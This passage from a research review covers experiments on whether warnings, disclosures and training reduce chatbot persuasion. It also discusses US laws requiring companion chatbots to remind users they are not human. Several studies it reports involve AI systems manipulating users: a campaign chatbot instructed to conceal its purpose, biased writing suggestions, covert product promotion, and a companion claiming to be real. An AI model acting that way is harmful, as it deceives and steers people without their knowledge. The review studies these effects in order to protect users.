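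Other studies have found that AI labels do affect how people judge a message or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, disclosing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people intended to use its advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

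Results from conversations about conspiracy theories also conflict. The same review cites an experiment by Ballot and others in which an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. In the experiment by Boissin and others mentioned earlier, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

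Labels have a clearer effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the image removes most of its value as evidence. Learning who wrote an argument about rent control, however, doesn't change how good the argument is.

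### Warnings about motives

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label, the position the chatbot would argue for, and the main part of its instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose. This group's attitudes shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as with the label alone. Everyone in the experiment, including people who saw no label, had learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, but that hint of a motive was evidently much less effective at limiting persuasion than full disclosure.

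People who saw the disclosure reported arguing back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. This is what persuasion knowledge theory predicts. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing back after measuring attitudes, so some people may have concluded that they must have argued back because they hadn't changed their minds.

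Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that LLMs can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning contained no information about the particular conversation. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5.

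Without a warning, attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position by an average of 8.4 points out of 100. With a warning, they moved 48% less (95% interval 37% to 60%). When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, rather than the four points you would get by taking 48% of 8.4. This is because the size of the shift varied greatly between topics and studies, and the two methods of averaging give them different weights.

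The percentage may also understate how much persuasion the warning prevented. The chatbot usually argued against participants' initial opinions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. So some of the shift would have occurred without any argument. Suppose this drift accounts for 2 points of an 8-point shift. A warning that reduced the shift to 4 points would then have cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, which is a reduction of two thirds rather than half.

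In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning. The 0.3-point difference is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from naming the side. If the benefit is small, that may be because the chatbot's first reply usually shows which side it is on.

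### Bias without a motive

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which a general warning did not work. The 2,144 US participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed not to make up evidence, then argued for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

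One group first read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This warning had no detectable effect. A second group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, which reduced the chatbot's effect by 23%. A third group read the same warning along with true information linking the head of OpenAI to that party, which reduced the effect by 28%.

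In their general warnings, DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a flaw that designers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand described a chatbot that might be trying to manipulate its user. A general warning may work by making users suspect the chatbot's motives. However, the studies also differed in their topics and outcome measures, so only an experiment that compared both warnings on the same topic could show this.

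DiGiuseppe and Robison also looked for signs of arguing back in the conversations themselves. They had an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. After the strongest warning, people wrote more and argued more but were not noticeably more dismissive. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the arguing took place before participants gave their final opinion. But it doesn't show that arguing back protected them, because people who find a chatbot unconvincing for some other reason will also argue with it.

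### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a longer form of training, a tutorial of about 15 minutes called LLMimic. Users play a language model going through three stages of training. They first choose the next word in a sentence, then answer questions by imitating example answers, and finally choose the better of two acceptable replies. A score on the screen rises or falls with each choice, and a short explanation follows.

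Of the 274 US participants, 141 used the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three persuasive chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one used any means to get money without naming a particular cause, and one promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers told participants that they would not lose real money, but asked them to act as if the payments were real.

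| Outcome | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 76% | 69% |
| Paid the chatbot that had no cause | 32% | 26% |
| Chose a promoted hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three combined | 59% | 48% |

The researchers report that the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds compare the number of people the chatbot persuaded with the number it didn't. The raw figures give

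odds ratio = (68 / 73) / (79 / 54) ≈ 0.64

The odds ratio is 0.58 after adjustment for the scenario and participants' backgrounds, which means 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = 0.045). The share of people persuaded fell by only about a fifth. The evidence is fairly weak, because the adjusted ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.99 and the unadjusted difference is just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06).

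Neither AI literacy nor trust in AI explained the tutorial's effect. The tutorial raised self-rated literacy from 51 to 55 out of 70, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Self-rated literacy may have been a poor mediator because people's confidence that they would notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions barely changed. The largest gain on any question, just over one point out of seven, was in their confidence that they could explain how AI learns from data. People may have become harder to persuade without realising it, or the questionnaire may have missed what they learned.

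The tutorial taught persuasion tactics as well as how models work. In its three stages, users saw examples of manipulative language, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, and were shown how LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. *Bad News* similarly teaches manipulation by having players practise it. The experiment can't show whether people resisted because they understood the training process or because they had learned to recognise these tactics. Learning to recognise the tactics is the more likely reason, since explaining how a model works did little on its own in the studies of error-catching described earlier. A version of the tutorial without the examples of persuasion would test this.

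Before using the chatbots, both groups also took a short quiz that included the statement that LLMs can personalise their messages to influence users. The quiz may have mildly warned the group that watched the video too, which would make the tutorial look less effective than it was.

### Influence that is hard to argue with

Warnings have failed when the AI influenced people without openly arguing for a position. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others tested an assistant that suggested biased text as people wrote (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*). Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect. The Transmitter reports that most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

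The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions did when presented as ordinary text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users write the biased opinions themselves, and writing an opinion can change what a person thinks. If so, a warning makes people suspicious of the assistant, but the sentence in front of them still feels like their own.

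In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of shoppers who chose a promoted book only slightly, from 61% to 56%. That removed about a sixth of the increase the persuasive chatbot had produced over a neutral one, though the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about a third.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have considered the sponsorship when judging whether the chatbot was biased. When asked afterwards which books the chatbot had favoured, even the warned group averaged only 35% accuracy. After the researchers fully explained the experiment, the share of this group who wanted to keep their book fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot without a warning.

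It would also have been difficult for shoppers to argue back. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a new tax can usually think of an objection, but a shopper who distrusts its praise for an unfamiliar novel knows only what the chatbot has said about the other novels.

### The conspiracy conversations

When Costello and colleagues used AI to argue people out of conspiracy theories, telling participants about the AI's goal had no clear effect. The table compares that result with the effects of other notices about motive or bias. A negative figure means the chatbot became more persuasive. Most of the ranges are approximate conversions of published intervals.

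| Study | Notice | Cut in the chatbot's effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its goal and hidden instructions | 52% | 34% to 71% |
| Orchinik and Rand | LLMs can manipulate and be one-sided | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It is biased against your party | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes some books, with labels | 17% | −3% to 36% |
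| Costello and colleagues | It will try to change your mind | 16% | −23% to 56% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased despite efforts to correct it | 2% | −12% to 17% |

For the conspiracy conversations, a halving of the persuasive effect is within the plausible range but unlikely. Costello and colleagues put the probability that at least half of the effect remained at 97% or more. A 28% reduction, like the one in the experiment on economic beliefs, is easily compatible with the data. The study had only about a 70% chance of detecting even a halving, so its null result is weak evidence against a smaller protective effect.

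If the difference is real, the wording is one likely cause. Participants in the conspiracy study learned that the AI had a goal, but the instructions still called it neutral. Similarly, a patient has little reason to discount a doctor's evidence just because the doctor is openly trying to persuade them to stop smoking. By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, and Orchinik and Rand warned that LLMs might present facts selectively.

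The topic probably matters too. As noted earlier, people who suspect a chatbot's motive have good reason to discount its case on housing policy, which may leave out important facts, but less reason to discount a fact about the moon landings that they can check. For example, someone who thinks the first landing was fake because the flag stood out without wind may learn that it had a rod along the top. If the rod existed, it explains the flag whatever the chatbot's motive.

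Good evidence does not always protect a message from the effects of disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also argued with facts, studies and expert opinions, and disclosure still halved its effect. The effect of disclosure seems to depend on whether the listener thinks the missing facts could change the conclusion. The experiment on economic beliefs fits this idea, since there was a professional consensus but participants could not easily check it, and the warnings had an intermediate effect. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different chatbots, scales and warnings. Researchers could test the idea by giving Orchinik and Rand's warning, without the assurance of neutrality, to people who are about to discuss a conspiracy theory.

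### Resistance or discernment

A warning can make people harder to persuade without making them better at judging arguments. For persuasion, discernment is the difference between how far sound arguments move people and how far misleading ones do. If sound arguments move people by 12 points and misleading ones by 8, discernment is 4 points. A warning that halves both effects reduces them to 6 and 4, and discernment falls to 2. Misleading arguments then sway people less, but people also learn less from sound ones.

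DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that warnings can make people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. The chatbot had instructions to be truthful and argued for the view of most economists, so resisting it usually meant keeping a mistaken belief. Without a warning, 34% of participants abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. The warning also made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots and less willing to use them again to challenge their opinions.

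The evidence is mixed on whether the LLMimic tutorial made people more discerning. The tutorial reduced the odds of donating to charity by about 29% and the odds of paying the chatbot with no charitable cause by about 26%, so people resisted both to a similar degree. The amounts suggest more discernment, because the average charity donation rose slightly, from $47 to $50, while the average payment to the other chatbot fell from $20 to $11. Both averages include people who paid nothing. However, only 22 people paid the other chatbot, 11 in each group, so a few large payments could account for the difference.

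Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered general trust in AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval that rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. They take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion specifically. But a person can trust AI in general and still reject a sound argument in a particular conversation, so the result doesn't show that the warning helped people tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that future warnings should preserve the benefits of accurate AI. On the contested questions they studied, keeping one's original opinion is often no worse than adopting the chatbot's, so resisting persuasion does less harm there than on questions of fact.

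None of these experiments varied both the warning and the honesty of the arguments. Doing so would require four groups, which would hear either sound or misleading arguments, with or without a warning. With 500 people per group, about as many as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had, such an experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the warning reduced the effect of misleading arguments by about 5 points more than it reduced the effect of sound ones.

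A warning that appears on every chatbot can't help people tell honest chatbots from manipulative ones. Disclosing a particular chatbot's instructions can, but only if the operator tells the truth. Operators have good reason not to, because disclosure halved the campaign's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A dishonest campaign could avoid these effects by hiding its instructions, and users accustomed to disclosures might take their absence as a sign of honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore recommend making disclosures binding and auditable.

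### How long the protection lasts

The experiments measured people's opinions or choices shortly after a warning or lesson, so they can't show whether the protection lasts. The effects of persuasion can last much longer, as in an earlier study by Costello and colleagues, where the fall in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months. People might also remember an argument after they have forgotten the reason to doubt its source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. If so, a warned group could drift towards the chatbot's position weeks after the conversation.

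Repeated warnings may also become less effective because, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, people could get used to a disclosure they see often. Their participants had to keep the card on the screen for at least ten seconds and continue the conversation for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, a user could dismiss the card immediately. A user could also read it and leave the conversation, and the disclosure would then protect better than the experiment suggests.

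The effects of training might last longer than those of a warning because training gives people practice, but the LLMimic study had no follow-up. Komissarov suspects that brief lessons are not enough, and has seen students move during a course from uncritical acceptance to frustration and then to more selective trust. There was no comparison group, however, so those students might have learned the same from using chatbots on their own.

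A follow-up study could measure participants' opinions again a month later, then have them discuss a new topic with a different chatbot without a warning. If people who had received a warning or training were still harder to persuade, they would have learned something they could use in other conversations. If their opinions on the first topic had held but they were no harder to persuade on the new one, the protection would have been limited to the first conversation, and people would need a new warning each time.

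## Reminding users that the chatbot is not human

People may need a warning about persuasion before every conversation. Several US states already make chatbot companies repeatedly remind users of a different point, that the chatbot is not human. Lawmakers hope these reminders will prevent emotional dependence, but there is less evidence that they work than that warnings about a chatbot's motives do.

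### What reminders assume

The simplest argument for reminders is that people become attached to a chatbot because they forget what it is, so reminding them should weaken the attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores argues more carefully that people know they are using an AI but start to react as they would to a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process of, in some cases, developing feelings and emotional attachment".

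These claims call for different reminders. Someone who thinks the chatbot is a person needs to be told only once that it isn't, while someone who knows this but gets absorbed in the conversation would need a reminder at the right moment, and probably more than one. Bores's version fits adults better, since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they had talked to an AI, even when it wasn't labeled as one.

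Users who take in the reminder that a chatbot is not human may still believe it has feelings, because something can have feelings without being human. Dog owners, for example, know that their dogs aren't human and love them anyway. Freire and colleagues point out that people can respond socially to a system without attributing human traits to it, or can think of a non-living thing as sentient.

### The law in December 2026

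New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users, adults as well as children, that the user "is not communicating with a human". Under section 1702 of the state's General Business Law, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the notice must be clear and conspicuous, in speech or writing. Operators must give it at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

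Some accounts add that the notice must say the companion can't feel human emotion. *New York AI Companion Models*, a compliance guide from plainstamp, gives that wording and links it to bill A6767. The enacted section doesn't contain that wording, so the required notice doesn't have to address whether the chatbot has feelings.

California's first law on the subject, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice to users in general only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The law firm Skadden observes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway. Known minors get more protection, including a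 reminder every three hours. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have given this reminder to everyone.

In September 2026 California passed a stricter law for children, called Adam's Law. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions" but sets no interval. These duties start on 1 July 2027. However, the law itself takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), and it deletes SB 243's rules for minors without giving a later date for the deletion. California therefore appears to have no reminder specifically for minors in the first half of 2027.

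| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | Start of use (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Since 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled | No set time | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours, with a prompt to take a break | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
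| California, Adam's Law | Children | Periodically during long interactions | From 1 July 2027 |

Other states are following. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws it compared require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Nine of these laws take effect in 2027. Washington's goes furthest, by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from telling any user that they are human.

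Most conversations end before the second notice, which appears after three hours. A New Yorker who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes every evening sees the opening notice each day but never the later one. It is also unclear which chatbots New York's rule covers. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* lists an exemption for systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company might argue that this exempts its general-purpose chatbot. Most people in Kirk and colleagues' UK survey who turned to AI for company or support had used that kind of chatbot.

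### An argument that reminders could do harm

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human may fail or even do harm. Their opinion paper reports no experiment of its own. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument, some steps of which are much better supported than others.

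Most users already know that a chatbot isn't human. *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026) reports Laestadius's account of a study in which she and Campos-Castillo examined how people described their use of the companion app Replika. Users had formed long friendships and romances with it, fully aware of what it was. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this state "dual consciousness". Such studies are good evidence that knowing doesn't always prevent attachment, but they can't show that knowing makes no difference, because they leave out anyone who lost interest in a companion when they remembered it wasn't human.

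Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may encourage them to confide in it. Campos-Castillo says that people open up to chatbots because they believe a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. User reviews support this. In *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, one reviewer liked being able to check in 20 times a day without burdening friends or family. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to prevent. It could also put users' privacy at risk because companion apps don't have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality, as Campos-Castillo notes in Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*.

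Some experimental evidence links confiding in chatbots with feeling closer to them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a three-week study in which a chatbot that revealed more about itself led users to reveal more and to feel more intimacy. But the researchers did not vary whether users remembered that it was a machine, so the study doesn't show whether a reminder makes users confide more.

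Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders may distress people who have nobody else. Users' accounts show that remembering a chatbot isn't human can hurt. The participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* who felt sad about confiding in an AI had just received its advice about a boyfriend she feared losing. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user whose chatbot claimed to be real. The user came to wish it were, and was upset to know it wasn't. A ban on such claims might have helped in that case, because the claim contributed to the problem. None of these accounts shows how often reminders would cause distress.

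Campos-Castillo and Laestadius are most concerned that a reminder could lead an isolated person to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo cites the final message of a young person who died. Laestadius adds that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved so erratically that it broke the illusion. These cases are a reason to word and time reminders very carefully, but a companion that suddenly acts out of character is quite different from a daily notice that the user expects.

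These steps are in some tension. If a reminder tells users nothing new, it shouldn't make them less attached, but it also shouldn't make them more talkative or lonelier. To do harm, it has to make them think about something they already know, which might also weaken their attachment. The argument can still hold, because a painful thought need not change how someone feels about whoever it concerns. A widow reminded of her husband's death may grieve more and still love him as much. But this needs to be shown for chatbots, and it may be true of only some users.

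The disagreement extends to when users should be reminded. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are riskiest when someone is seeking support for loneliness, and want research on when to pause them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, which is also when Bores's interruption would presumably help most. Researchers would have to vary the timing of reminders to find out who is right.

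### Introducing the chatbot as a human or a machine

Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot when it was introduced as human. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people confide in machines because machines don't judge. The original paper is *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues.

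In one study, 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both asked about topics such as health, work and social life. Participants wrote longer replies to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Most suspected both were chatbots, so the introduction had an effect even on people who doubted it. This suggests that a machine label could also affect people who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

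However, the result only partly contradicts the argument about disclosure. Participants' replies to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, and a longer reply isn't necessarily more intimate. A person can admit to a drinking problem in six words. The topics were also fairly neutral, whereas fear of judgement should matter most for things people are ashamed of. Sam also had a human name and a job as well as a human label, and any of these could have encouraged people to write more.

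*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 participants. The studies used a text version of the "Fast Friends" procedure, which helps strangers form a relationship quickly, with replies that either humans or an LLM had written beforehand. In emotionally deep conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. They apparently felt closer because the AI revealed more about itself.

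This is better evidence that knowing what one is talking to can limit closeness, at least at a first meeting. It fits Banks and Li's small experiment, in which people who read that a Replika companion had no mind found it slightly less companionable. But Replika users have never thought the companion was a human stranger, so a reminder can't correct that belief. The laws require repeating the machine label during a long relationship, and neither Warren-Smith's team nor Kleinert's tested this.

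Researchers could test reminders directly by randomly assigning regular users of a companion app to different notices, then comparing how much they confide, how dependent they become and how distressed they feel. Detecting rare harms would require a very large sample. If reminders raised the share of users who have suicidal thoughts in a given month from 1% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to detect the change reliably. It would also need careful ethical oversight. Laestadius told Kokal that chatbot companies hold the most useful data. She would like them to share it with researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings.

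### The case for reminders

An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to include these notices, and there are good reasons for them even if they don't reduce attachment in most adults. A young child may not know what a chatbot is, and we can't infer much about that child from studies of adults who chose a companion app. Some adults also become confused during use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI really is conscious. A notice at sign-up would come too early to correct beliefs that form during use, while a repeated notice could correct this one only if it addressed consciousness, which New York's required statement doesn't.

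Consent is another reason to tell users that a chatbot is not human. People deciding whether to share a secret are entitled to know what they are sharing it with, whatever they decide. Laestadius agrees that a chatbot should never lie about its status and that companies shouldn't market one ambiguously. She objects only to reminding people who already know. Consent doesn't require those reminders, because a clear notice at the start and an honest reply to anyone who asks would be enough.

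A notice costs the company almost nothing to add, as supporters can also point out, but the harm to users depends on how many it upsets. Suppose that a notice reaches a million people, 2% of whom didn't know they were talking to an AI. It informs those 20,000 people and tells the other 980,000 something they already knew. If it distresses 1% of the second group, it harms 9,800 people. Nobody has good estimates of either percentage for users of companion chatbots, though the share who don't know they are talking to an AI is probably higher among children.

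### Breaks, other people and less human-like design

Interrupting a conversation might help even without a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. SB 243 combines the reminder for minors with a prompt to take a break, so even if the notice helped, it would be hard to tell which part was responsible. From July 2027, Adam's Law will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. The daily limit covers all of one operator's chatbots, but a child could switch to another company's. Time limits avoid the risk of telling lonely people that their companion isn't human, though losing access can be upsetting too. In Fang and colleagues' trial, longer use was associated with more dependence, but dependent people may talk for longer, so shorter sessions might not make them less dependent.

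Another option is to direct users towards people. All 12 state laws require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but most lonely users aren't in a crisis. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot that acted as a supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This shows the value of human contact more than that of a referral, because the researchers supplied a partner. A chatbot's suggestion to call a friend is of little use to someone who has none.

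Companies can also change what the chatbot does. New York will require such changes from 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law in October. The text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to minors and to anyone whose age the company hasn't verified. For these users, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive, experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with them. It also may not flatter them or use personal matters they shared more than 12 hours earlier. Adults who have verified their age get only the reminders, so their companion can still tell them it missed them, even just after a reminder.

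Changing the chatbot's behaviour has the best experimental support of these options, because the colder versions in Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial produced less attachment. But not every human-like feature has the same effect. Fang and colleagues found no significant overall difference between text, a neutral voice and a more engaging one. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes a study in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual interface cue, so removing such cues could make people confide more. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' over-reliance on companions, instead recommends that the chatbot not express jealousy or distress when someone leaves, or imply that it has needs the user must meet, and that users be able to delete its memories of them.
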